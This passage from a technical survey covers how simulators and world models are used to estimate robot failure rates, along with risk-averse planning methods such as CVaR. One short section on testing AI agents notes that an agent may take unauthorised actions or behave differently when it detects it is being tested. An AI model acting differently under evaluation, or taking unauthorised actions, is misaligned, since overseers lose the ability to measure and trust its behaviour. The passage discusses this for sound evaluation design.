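Mohammadi Kashani and colleagues prefer the 34-metre plan because its execution time had a variance of 0.02, compared with 1.92 for the shortest plan. If these are in seconds squared, the standard deviations are 0.14 and 1.4 seconds. A spread of 1.4 seconds in a five-minute mission poses little danger, and the shortest plan would still finish first about three times out of four. The obvious danger is a collision in the narrow gap between two tanks. The simulator logged collisions, but the paper gives no counts, and even ten runs without one would be compatible with a collision probability of 26%. The paper also includes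 no trial with a real robot, so it is still unknown whether the preferred plan fails less often.

More detail does matter for finding failures, at least in driving. *SimFusion* (2026) ran the same generated traffic scenarios in a detailed simulator and a less detailed one. Their pass-or-fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving program and 62.3% for another, but nearly all the matches were scenarios without a failure. Both simulators produced a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, and most of the mismatches were failures that occurred only in the detailed simulator. By these figures, the less detailed simulator reproduced fewer than one in seven of the detailed simulator's failures.

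Overall agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare. If a policy fails in 2% of real missions, a simulator in which nothing fails agrees with reality 98% of the time. It is more useful to measure the share of real failures that also occur in the simulator and the share of simulated failures that also occur in reality.

Comparing several simulators can expose faults in one of them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a car that left its lane in one simulator but not in the others. But comparison cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from every simulator, such as sand that could trap a rover.

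### Matched runs

Measuring model error requires comparing the simulator with the real world. In a *matched run*, the tester starts the same policy from the same situation in both and compares what happens.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small model car on indoor tracks. They ran matched scenarios in four ways:

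- entirely in simulation
- with the real car moving but seeing only simulated images
- with the real car seeing its real camera images, into which a program had inserted virtual obstacles
- entirely in reality

Comparing these settings separates errors in how the simulated car moves from errors in what it sees. Errors in what it sees contributed more to the differences in its driving. Pure simulation also understated how much real driving varies from run to run. The third setting, with virtual obstacles in real images, reproduced real failures best, and it is a practical compromise because hitting a virtual obstacle does no damage. The experiment used one small vehicle in two rooms, so errors in movement may matter more for a full-size car or a rover.

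Most of the recent matched tests involve robot arms and learned simulators. These simulators, called *world models*, are neural networks that predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. The policy uses the predicted images to choose its next action, and the process repeats. Nobody has to program the physics or build each scene by hand. Another approach, used in *PolaRiS* (2025), is to scan a real scene and reconstruct it in a conventional simulator.

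Researchers usually summarise how well simulated success rates match real ones with two numbers. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the policies' real and simulated success rates lie on a rising straight line. The *mean maximum rank violation* averages each policy's worst ranking error, which is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. If three policies really succeed in 90%, 80% and 60% of runs and the simulator swaps the first two, the mean is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.067.

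Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used a video model to predict how well eight Google DeepMind policies would control a two-armed robot across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked the predictions in more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the policies accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. They then added distracting toys, changed the background or substituted unfamiliar objects, first by editing images and then with real props. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that distracting toys would hurt performance the least and unfamiliar objects the most.

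*RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced a public leaderboard of real robot trials, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 matched sessions each. The second test was easier in one respect, because the world model received the policy's recorded actions, so its errors could not change what the policy did. *DreamTrue* (2026) also supplied recorded actions, but compared its results with a conventional simulator instead of a real robot.

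| Study | Reference | What was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | real robot | one policy under different kinds of alteration | correlation 0.86, rank violation 0.06 |
| *RoboWorld* | real robots | 8 policies | correlation 0.989, rank correlation 0.970 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | real robots | 6 policies | correlation 0.983, rank violation 0.002 |
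| *DreamTrue* | simulator | 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty | rank correlation 0.937, mean error 7.1 points |

These correlations are high but are based on few data points. With six policies, a correlation of 0.983 has a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 0.998. The correlation of 0.86 in the first row would have an interval from about −0.1 to 0.99 even with five conditions.

### Good rankings with wrong rates

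Simulated failure rates can correlate perfectly with real ones and still be too low by a factor of ten. Suppose three policies fail in 10%, 20% and 30% of real runs, but in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated ones. The correlation is exactly 1 and the rank violation is 0.

A designer choosing between policies may need only their ranking, and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) defends these simulators on that ground. A mission team that has set a limit on the failure probability needs the absolute rate, and the published errors are large compared with such limits. An average error of 7 percentage points matters little when policies succeed between 20% and 80% of the time, but it makes a simulated failure rate of 2% almost meaningless.

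The direction of the error also varies. The success rates predicted by Choromanski and colleagues were too low, which is the safer mistake. Many other world models predict success too often, which *MiraBench* (2026) calls *optimism bias*. In one of its examples, a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video shows a clean grasp and lift. The suggested cause is that the training data contain mostly successful attempts, so the model tends to predict success whatever the robot does.

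*DreamTrue* gives a measure of this bias. For the unimproved model, the line that best fits the predictions is

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

A policy that never succeeds would get a predicted success rate of 8.7%, and one that succeeds 20% of the time would get 27%. One that succeeds 90% of the time would get 91.4%, so the bias nearly disappears for good policies, at least on average. Additional training on the consequences of different actions cut the mean error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The test apparently used ten recorded runs per combination, so the remaining error is still equivalent to a net miscount of about 0.7 runs in ten.

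*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that tasks were easier in both world models it tested than in reality. It used only five real runs for each task and policy, too few to estimate how much easier they were.

A model can become less optimistic on average without getting better at telling good actions from bad ones, so the average alone can mislead a tester. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that training on new failures reduced optimism by 12.4 percentage points but also lowered the values the model gave to actions that succeed. In another comparison, a model was trained with every altered run labelled a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. Its optimism also fell, but it distinguished good actions from bad ones much less well than a model trained on the correct labels.

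*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), another survey, points out that agreement between simulated and real rankings also depends on which policies the researchers tested. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulator. A planner or learner that optimises inside the simulator will tend to find such errors, just as a route planner favours routes that the map shows as shorter than they are.

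### Failing for the right reasons

Simulated and real failure rates can match by coincidence, even when the failures have different causes. Suppose a rover fails in 5% of real missions because its wheels sink, and in 5% of simulated ones because it hits rocks. A designer who routes the rover farther from rocks will lower the simulated rate to almost zero without helping the real rover.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested seven world models for this problem. They separated planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one, and recorded the stage of the task at which each failure occurred. On simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with 50 reference runs per policy and task, the models misestimated the frequencies of the two types by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. Even the model that best tracked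 the policies' success rates was poor at showing which policies fail at which stage.

Zhang and colleagues also chose pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate drops, for example because a basket has moved a little further away. The world models understated the drop in 95.2% of these comparisons, measured against a conventional simulator. In a world model's curve of failure rate against size of alteration, a policy that breaks down abruptly in the conventional simulator would therefore seem to tolerate the alteration. The benchmark includes 400 runs on a real humanoid robot, but it tests the drops only in simulation.

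A predicted video can look realistic and still show the wrong outcome. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare predicted videos with real robot trials and score them from 0 to 3, where 1 meant a stable, convincing video with the wrong outcome. The data came from 324,000 video segments chained together in groups of 20 to 30, or about 11,000 to 16,000 complete trials. How reliably a model predicted real outcomes depended much more on whether its video kept following the robot's actions over a long run than on how realistic it looked at any moment.

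Long runs are difficult for these simulators. The trials of Choromanski and colleagues lasted eight seconds, too short to show a failure that takes a minute to develop. Sometimes an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching another.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

If a tester knows how far the simulator is off on average, they can subtract the error. *Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method for doing this with a measured amount of uncertainty. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots. The tester draws n environments at random, and runs the policy in each of them both in reality and in simulation. The policy then runs in N further environments in simulation only. With Y for a real result and f for a simulated one,

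corrected estimate = (average of f over the N simulated runs) + (average of Y − f over the n matched runs)

The second average estimates the model error. Adding it makes the estimate right on average even if the simulator is badly wrong, as long as the matched environments are a random sample of those the robot will meet.

Take a rover that fails on 8 of 100 real missions, while simulated copies of the same missions produce 4 failures. In 10,000 further simulated missions the failure rate is 3%. The corrected estimate is

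3% + (8% − 4%) = 7%

How much the simulation helps depends on how often the same missions fail in simulation and in reality. If 3 missions failed both times, 5 failed only in reality and 1 failed only in simulation, the differences Y − f have a variance of 6/100 − 0.04² = 0.0584, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is 2.4 percentage points. The 100 real missions alone give a failure rate of 8% with a standard error of 2.7 points. Adding the ten thousand simulated missions therefore reduces the standard error about as much as adding 25 real ones would.

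When failures are rare, the correction helps if the failures that the simulator reproduced outnumber its false alarms. Here they do, by 3 to 1. This condition follows from comparing two variances. The variance of the real results is roughly proportional to the number of real failures. The variance of the differences between real and simulated results is roughly proportional to the number of real failures that the simulator missed plus the number of false alarms.

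Badithela and colleagues measured such gains with a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, using a score between 0 and 1 for partial success. They had about 120 real objects with 3D copies, and more than 2,000 further objects in simulation. For a policy trained only on tomatoes, the average real score over 60 objects was 0.246. The simulated score was 0.188 on the same objects and 0.174 on 700 others. The corrected estimate is

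0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232

Calculated from the published variances, the standard error falls from 0.042 to about 0.03. Badithela and colleagues used wider intervals that are valid for any number of runs, and these narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The method reached that width with just over 25% fewer real trials than would have been needed without simulation.

The correlation between real and simulated scores on the same object was 0.72 in this experiment. In a second experiment, with a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was a little over 20%. In a third, the correlation was −0.05 and the simulations did not help. The policy in the third experiment had an average real score of 0.983, which left little variation to predict. Policies close to deployment will often have similarly high scores with little variation.

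These correlations are much lower than those in the table above because they compare results in single environments rather than each policy's average result. A simulator can therefore be useful for choosing the better policy even if it can't be used to predict which missions will fail.

Adding simulated runs soon stops helping. In the second experiment, 500 extra simulated runs gave almost all the benefit, because the uncertainty of the correction depends on the number of matched runs. With 60 matched runs, more computation cannot remove that uncertainty. Methods that rely more heavily on the simulator may give intervals that are too narrow. Badithela and colleagues found that the intervals from one such method, based on control variates, contained the true mean less often as the amount of simulated data increased.

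The correction is also weakest for rare hazards, where testers most want it. A hazard that strikes 1 mission in 500 has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 matched missions. If it doesn't appear, the measured correction for it is zero, and the estimate keeps its original error.

### ACAS X and the rules for automated driving

The best-known planned policy to enter service largely on the basis of simulation is ACAS X, a family of systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored it, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory did much of the early development. Like the aircraft policy in *Policy Validation*, it uses a table computed in advance from a Markov decision process to choose its advice.

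Real close encounters between aircraft are too rare to use for testing such a table. Lincoln Laboratory therefore built statistical *encounter models* from radar recordings of aircraft over the United States. The researchers estimated how speeds, turns, climb rates and relative positions occur together and change over time. A program can then generate as many different encounters as needed, with realistic statistics.

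Testers run each encounter with and without the system and report the *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

In a near collision, two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end that way without the system. With the system, 60 of those still do, and so do 40 others that would have ended safely without its advice. The risk ratio is then 100/1,000 = 0.1. Reporting the 40 separately is useful because the system caused them.

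Some model errors affect the ratio of two failure rates less than they affect the rates themselves. If the encounter model makes every kind of close encounter twice as frequent as it really is, both rates double and the ratio stays the same. An error in how quickly pilots respond does change the ratio, because it affects only the runs with the system.

Flight tests with prototypes checked the simulations' assumptions about sensors, tracking and the timing of advice, but staged flights are far too few to measure a collision probability. Researchers later used mathematical analysis to work out conditions under which advice is certain to keep two aircraft apart, and found situations in which the advice of a version then under development violated them. Such situations may occur too rarely in random encounters for a tester to notice.

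The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles lets manufacturers use virtual tests if they show that the simulation is credible. They must state the simulation's purpose and limits, compare its results with physical tests, and account for the remaining uncertainty. Approval also involves physical tests of the vehicle.

The idea that credibility depends on purpose matches what engineers report. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), practitioners from several companies judged a simulator by whether it was good enough for a particular question. They described lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to simulate faithfully. A simulator may therefore show whether a car plans a sensible path around a parked van, but not whether its camera detects the van at dusk.

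### AI agents in simulated and live settings

Testers of AI agents count a different kind of failure, such as unauthorised actions. They can run the agent in a simulation with invented accounts and servers, or on real systems under close supervision. Either method gives a failure rate for the tasks tested, which is subject to sampling error like any other.

The model error has two other sources. An agent may behave differently if it sees signs that it is being tested, which could raise or lower the rate. Testers also tend to choose tasks that make the unwanted action tempting. If an agent takes the action in 5% of these runs, and one task in 1,000 in ordinary use is similarly tempting, the rate in use would be 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. This estimate holds only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings and never takes the action on the other 999 tasks. The test measures only the 5%,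 so the other figures have to come from records of actual use.

### An affordable source of failures, or false assurance

The first argument for simulation is that testing real robots takes a lot of human work. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation of 2,500 real robot runs that took 100 hours of human work. At that pace, testing one policy against a 0.1% failure limit, with no failures allowed, would take about 120 hours, and a 0.01% limit would take about 1,200 hours. *RoboWorld* repeated its whole comparison of eight policies in 100 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

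Some tests are also too dangerous to run for real. Choromanski and colleagues used their video model to look for harmful behaviour. In one predicted video, a robot told to grab a block quickly made contact with a person's hand. In another, a robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both behaviours occurred again when the researchers restaged the scenes with props. Such a search is useful even if the simulator's failure rates are unreliable, because researchers can confirm each predicted failure with a real test.

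The opposing view is that a low simulated failure rate encourages people to deploy a system with real weaknesses that the simulator leaves out. The evidence for this is fairly strong, and in every case the error made the policy look safer. Failures occurred in the detailed driving simulator but not in the less detailed one. World models turned failed grasps into successful ones and smoothed over the conditions in which policies break down.

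In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish real data used to build a simulator from real data used to test its predictions. A map scanned from an actual street makes the simulated street realistic, but it doesn't show that cars crash in the simulation as often as they do on the actual street.

Both sides can be right, because simulated failures and simulated successes differ as evidence. A tester can try to reproduce a simulated failure in reality and discard it if it turns out to be an artefact, but nobody can check a million simulated successes this way. Confidence in the successes has to come from a record of how often real failures also appeared in the simulator.

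A team can build that record from its own accidents. Suppose a fleet of rovers has had 20 real failures, and engineers can reproduce 15 of them in the simulator without adding anything to it. The simulator then cannot produce about a quarter of real failures (95% interval 9% to 49%). Even if everything else in it is accurate, the real failure probability is about a third higher than the simulated one, and could be almost twice the simulated one.

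## Using the failure rate to choose a policy

A mission team usually has several policies to test. A planner can produce a dozen by varying the collision penalty or the risk level, and the team then has to weigh each policy's failure rate against the time and fuel it uses.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose a team tests six rover policies on 1,000 altered maps, running each policy once on every map. The table shows the mean number of moves on the maps where all six policies arrived, so a policy can't get a lower mean by crashing on the hard maps.

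| Policy | Mean cost (moves) | Failures in 1,000 runs | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 180 | 20% |
| B | 51 | 60 | 7.4% |
| C | 53 | 64 | 7.8% |
| D | 55 | 12 | 1.9% |
| E | 60 | 11 | 1.8% |
| F | 66 | 2 | 0.6% |

On a plot, each policy is a point, with mean cost on the horizontal axis and failure rate on the vertical. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. B dominates C, so the team can discard C. The remaining points form the trade-off curve. E is on the curve only because it had one fewer failure than D, and it takes five more moves per mission. A difference of one failure is not meaningful here, so the team can discard E too.

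If the team set a maximum failure rate of 2% before the test, it should choose the cheapest policy whose upper limit is below 2%, which is D. If the maximum was 1%, it should choose F. Either way, the team should test the chosen policy again on a fresh set of runs, because it picked that policy from several candidates.

The curve also shows how many extra moves it takes to avoid each failure. Switching from A to B adds 3 moves per mission and prevents 0.12 failures per mission, or 25 extra moves for each failure avoided. That figure rises to 83 from B to D and to 1,100 from D to F. A team without a fixed limit can compare these figures with the number of extra moves it would accept to save a rover.

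### What a 5% limit bought

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, compared the safest available policies with policies that may fail in up to 5% of runs. A simulated robot crosses a square room at constant speed, past two long obstacles. It can turn every 0.1 seconds, and each turn has a random error of up to 15 degrees. The quick route goes through a gap one and a half steps wide between the first obstacle and the wall. The other route goes around the far end of that obstacle.

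Otsubo planned with two objectives. One is the mean cost of successful runs, and the other also counts what failed runs cost. Each policy then made 100,000 simulated runs:

| Policy | Mean cost of successful runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Safest available, successful runs only | 19.34 | 9 |
| Safest available, failed runs included | 19.32 | 12 |
| Up to 5% failures, successful runs only | 16.10 | 3,014 |
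| Up to 5% failures, failed runs included | 16.11 | 3,014 |

Allowing some failures lowered the cost of successful runs by 17% but made collisions at least 250 times as frequent. Whether the safest policies are too conservative, as Otsubo calls them, depends on the cost of a collision. Setting the mean costs of the first and third policies equal, as in the two-route example, gives a break-even collision cost of about 124, or roughly six complete trips. If a crash costs more than that, as it would for a robot that nobody can repair, the detour is the better choice.

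The relaxed policies failed in 3.0% of runs, well below the permitted 5%, mostly because of how the planner measures failure. To make the problem solvable, Otsubo replaces the failure probability with a discounted quantity that is always at least as large. It counts a run that arrives after N steps as 1 − 0.999ᴺ of a failure, which is 1.6% for a run of 16 steps. If each step has a cost of 1, as the figures suggest, the actual limit on the failure rate was about 3.5%.

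The best policy under a failure limit may also be a random choice between two policies. With a limit of 1%, for example, the robot could choose at random before each trip, using the third policy 33% of the time and the first policy otherwise. The average cost of successful runs would then be about 18.3. The overall failure probability would be 1%, but a third of the trips would have a 3% risk of failure, which a team with a single rover may not accept.

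In a second test, Otsubo raised the cost of hitting the wall from 1 to 100 per step and left the cost of hitting an obstacle at 1. Under the relaxed policy that counts failed runs, wall collisions fell from 250 to zero, but obstacle collisions rose from 2,764 to 3,083. Both kinds of collision count equally toward the limit, so the planner replaced wall collisions with lower-cost obstacle collisions. The relaxed policy that ignores the cost of failed runs still hit the wall 264 times.

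### Five ways to compute a safer policy

In the table, C is the total cost of a run and P(F) is the probability of failure. In the first two rows, C does not include any penalty for failure.

| Method | The planner minimises | The setting controls |
|---|---|---|
| Larger penalty | E[C] + λ · P(F) | the price λ of a failure |
| Chance constraint | E[C], subject to P(F) ≤ ε | the failure probability in the model |
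| CVaR | CVaR of C at level α | the mean cost of the worst fraction α of runs |
| EVaR | EVaR of C at level α | a more cautious bound on that mean |
| Robust planning | the highest E[C] over a set of models | the mean cost in the worst model of the set |

**A larger penalty** is the easiest option to try, because ordinary value iteration still works. But the designer learns the resulting failure probability only after computing the policy, and may have to raise λ several times to get it below a limit. This method can also miss policies on the trade-off curve. If we treat the counts in the first table as exact, E beats D only if λ is above 5,000, but F beats E once λ is above 667, so no value of λ makes E the best policy.

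**A chance constraint** limits the failure probability directly. The limit holds only in the planner's model, so a policy planned with a 5% limit may fail far more often on an altered map.

When failure means exceeding a given cost, limiting the CVaR also limits the failure probability. In *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria*, Carpin, Chow and Pavone consider a robot that has to reach a target before a deadline, where driving faster raises the chance of failure. They minimise the CVaR of the undiscounted cost because nobody knows in advance when a robot's mission will end. If the cost is travel time, the CVaR at level 5% is the average time of the slowest 5% of runs. If that average is below the deadline, at most 5% of runs are late, because if more were late, the average would be above the deadline.

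For other failures, a lower CVaR need not mean fewer of them. Suppose successful runs cost 20 under two policies. The first loses the rover in 5% of runs, at a cost of 100 each. The second gets it stuck for a while in 8% of runs, at a cost of 50 each. At level 10%, the CVaRs are

first policy: (5 × 100 + 5 × 20)/10 = 60

second policy: (8 × 50 + 2 × 20)/10 = 44

The second policy has the lower CVaR but the higher failure rate, because CVaR also depends on how bad each failure is. The team may want to account for severity, but then a single failure rate is the wrong test, and the team should count losses and delays separately. Long detours in successful runs can also reverse the ranking. A policy that fails in 3% of runs at a cost of 60 and otherwise costs 40 has a CVaR of 46. One that fails in 5% of runs at the same cost and otherwise costs 20 has a CVaR of 40.

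**Robust planning** requires a list of the models that might be true. For the rover, the list could include every map on which each rock lies at most one cell from its mapped position. A rover that never slips is safe on all these maps if it avoids each rock's mapped cell and the four cells around it. On the grid of Chow and colleagues, this rules out at most 400 of 3,392 cells, or 12%, so a route probably exists. The method ignores how likely each map is, so it gives the same answer whether rocks shift often or almost never.

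General robust planning is much harder to compute. The usual shortcut is to let the worst case occur again at every step, and Chow and colleagues call the result very conservative.

### CVaR as protection against a wrong model

Chow and colleagues computed their CVaR policy on the nominal map, and it still failed in only 5 of 400 runs on altered ones. Their explanation is a theorem that links CVaR to errors in the model. Imagine an adversary who may change the transition probabilities, as long as no run becomes more than k times as likely as before. Then

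CVaR at level 1/k = the highest mean cost that the adversary can cause

The proof takes four steps:

1. The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities. If the adversary multiplies these by factors δ₁, δ₂, …, the probability of the run changes by the factor d = δ₁ · δ₂ · …
2. The mean cost in the changed model is the sum of P(run) · d(run) · C(run) over all runs. Each d lies between 0 and k, and the changed probabilities must still add up to 1.
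3. To make this sum as large as possible, the adversary gives the factor k to the most expensive runs. Once those runs had an original probability of 1/k in total, they now have a probability of 1, and nothing is left for the others.
4. The mean cost is now the average over the worst 1/k of the original runs, which is the CVaR.

In the earlier example, 95 of 100 runs cost 20 and 5 cost 60. At level 10%, k is 10. The adversary raises the probability of the 60-cost runs from 5% to 50%. The mean cost is then 40, which equals the CVaR found before.

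*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar interpretation of EVaR. The adversary may choose any probabilities q′ whose distance from the original q, measured by the sum of q′ · ln(q′/q), is at most ln(1/α). At α = 10%, the adversary can raise the probability of the expensive runs from 5% to about 89%, which makes the mean 55.

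The theorem needs a small correction. Chow and colleagues let each factor depend only on the time step and the two states of the transition, but the adversary in step 3 may need to choose factors based on the whole run so far. If it can't, it sometimes can't reach the maximum. The CVaR is then an upper limit on the damage, so the protection remains.

The limit on d applies to the whole run. At level 0.11, as in the 2015 test, k is about 9. An adversary who doubles the probability of a bad slip at three steps has used a factor of 8, which leaves almost none of the limit for the rest of the trip.

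#### Events with zero probability

The theorem does not cover an event that the model rules out, because multiplying zero by k still gives zero. Hitting a rock that has shifted onto a free cell is such an event. On the nominal map, driving into that cell never causes a collision, whatever the slip probabilities. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore doesn't apply to the altered maps on which Chow and colleagues tested their policy.

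The policy probably did well because it keeps the rover away from mapped rocks. The adversary can raise the chance of slipping into a rock beside the path from 1.25% to about 11%, so the planner chooses paths farther from the rocks. That distance also helps against map errors, because a rock that shifts by one cell usually lands where the rover doesn't drive.

Rocks missing from the map could have the opposite effect. At the earlier density of 0.003 unmapped rocks per cell, the risk-neutral policy has a 13% chance of meeting at least one on its route of about 46 moves, and the CVaR policy has a 15.5% chance on its route of 56 moves. If the rover can't see these rocks, the CVaR policy would probably fail more often because it drives further.

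### An error in the CVaR algorithm

Chow and colleagues' algorithm tracks a changing risk level along with the rover's position. It relies on a rule that splits the CVaR of a run into the CVaRs of its possible continuations, each at its own risk level. Hau and colleagues proved that this rule is correct for evaluating a fixed policy but can fail when a planner uses it to find the best policy.

Their counterexample uses rewards, so higher numbers are better. An agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In state 2 it earns 10. In state 1 it can either take 0 for certain or gamble, losing 50 with probability 0.4 and winning 100 with probability 0.6. The objective is the CVaR at level 50%, the average over the worst half of outcomes:

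taking 0: the worst half of outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0

gambling: (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14

The best achievable value is 0. The algorithm returns 4, which no policy can achieve.

The error arises because the algorithm reverses the order of the choices. In the real problem, the planner commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the probabilities that hurt that policy most. The adversary makes state 1 certain if the planner chose the safe action, and gives it a probability of 0.4, all of it on the loss, if the planner chose the gamble. In the algorithm, the adversary has to settle on one probability before the planner responds. The best compromise is 0.6, which gives a value of 4.

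The program can also choose the wrong action. With that compromise, the risk level in state 1 is 0.6, where both actions have a value of exactly 0. The program may therefore pick the gamble and report a value of 4 for a policy whose real CVaR is −14. Storing values at more risk levels does not help.

The rover policy tested in 2015 may therefore not have had the lowest CVaR, and its computed cost may have been too low. The failure count is unaffected, since it came from running the policy the program produced. But the count can no longer be confidently attributed to minimising CVaR. An optimal CVaR policy might fail more or less often than 5 times in 400.

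Hau and colleagues point out that methods adding the cost so far, rather than a risk level, to the state do not have this problem. The nested measures that Ahmadi and colleagues used also avoid it, because with these measures the step-by-step rule defines the objective.

### One risk level for the mission or one for every step

With total CVaR at level 1/k, the adversary can make a run at most k times as likely. With nested CVaR, it can multiply the probability of each step by up to k, so a run of T steps can become up to kᵀ times as likely.

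*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which an agent can either accept a certain loss of 4 or gamble. The gamble leads to a gain of 2 with probability 0.9. Its worst result is a loss of 5, which requires four unlucky steps in a row, each with probability 0.1, and so has a probability of 1 in 10,000. At level 0.1, nested CVaR multiplies the probability of each unlucky step by 10, so it evaluates the gamble as a certain loss of 5. An agent using nested CVaR therefore accepts the loss of 4.

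They also compared three kinds of agent on a grid with lava along the bottom. Leaving the grid on the right is the goal and earns 3, leaving on the left means quitting and costs 2, and falling into the lava costs 15. Every move may push the agent down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so as moves to the left. At level 0.18, the agents behave as follows:

- The agent with total CVaR heads for the goal from every cell, even from the row just above the lava.
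- An agent that applies CVaR at level 0.18 afresh to its whole future at each step sets out for the goal but turns back if it slips down.
- The agent with nested CVaR quits at the start.

The nested agent would almost never fall into the lava, but it would never reach the goal either. The same may be true of some of Ahmadi and colleagues' cautious rovers.

Oddly, total CVaR can also make an agent bolder after bad luck. At level 0.18, an agent that slips down to the bottom row carries on past the lava, though it would quit if it had started there. Viewed from the start, that stretch was already among the worst 18% of outcomes, and carrying on improves their average. A mission team may find this hard to accept in a rover. The agent that starts afresh at each step avoids this problem, but it abandons its plans halfway and so makes both the outward trip and the retreat. A robot that replans as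 it drives, always with the same risk level, is such an agent.

Gagne and Dayan computed the total-CVaR policy with Chow and colleagues' method, so the correction by Hau and colleagues applies to that policy too. The example with the four unlucky steps does not depend on that method.

### Caution, risk levels and tuning

Risk-averse policies can be too cautious. Critics can point to Otsubo's safest policies, which took 20% longer to avoid a 3% chance of collision, and to the nested agent that gives up a goal it could reach. A test can measure this excess caution. Counting the runs that reach the goal reveals a policy that never sets out, and the trade-off curve shows how much performance is lost for each failure avoided. A planner can also make arrival a requirement. Ahmadi and colleagues note that their constraints, which they use for fuel budgets, can represent mission objectives such as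 reaching a goal.

The risk level is difficult to choose because it doesn't limit the failure rate. A CVaR policy at level 0.11 failed in 1.25% of Chow and colleagues' runs, while a nested CVaR policy at level 0.2 failed in 22% of runs on Ahmadi and colleagues' largest grid. Behaviour can also change abruptly with the level. On the lava grid, the three agents act more alike at levels well above or below 0.18, either all heading for the goal or all quitting, so each must switch from one behaviour to the other somewhere in between.

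It therefore makes sense to treat the level as a tuning parameter and not interpret its value. The designer computes a policy at each of perhaps ten levels, tests them all and chooses one by failure rate and cost. If results change sharply between neighbouring levels, the chosen policy may depend on small details of the model, and a level further from the change is safer.

Choosing the level by testing may also produce a policy that suits only the test maps. If every test map shifts rocks by one cell, the designer will choose the policy that leaves one cell of clearance, which may fail if a rock moves by two. Testing on new maps drawn from the same distribution would not reveal this. The designer should therefore reserve some kinds of alteration, such as larger shifts or unmapped rocks, for testing the chosen policy.

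Adding some risk-neutral policies with heavier collision penalties to the same plot is also useful, because the published rover experiments left them out. If they fail as rarely as the CVaR policies at the same mean cost, the team can use the simpler method. If the CVaR policies fail less often at that cost, their extra computation provides a benefit that a larger penalty does not.
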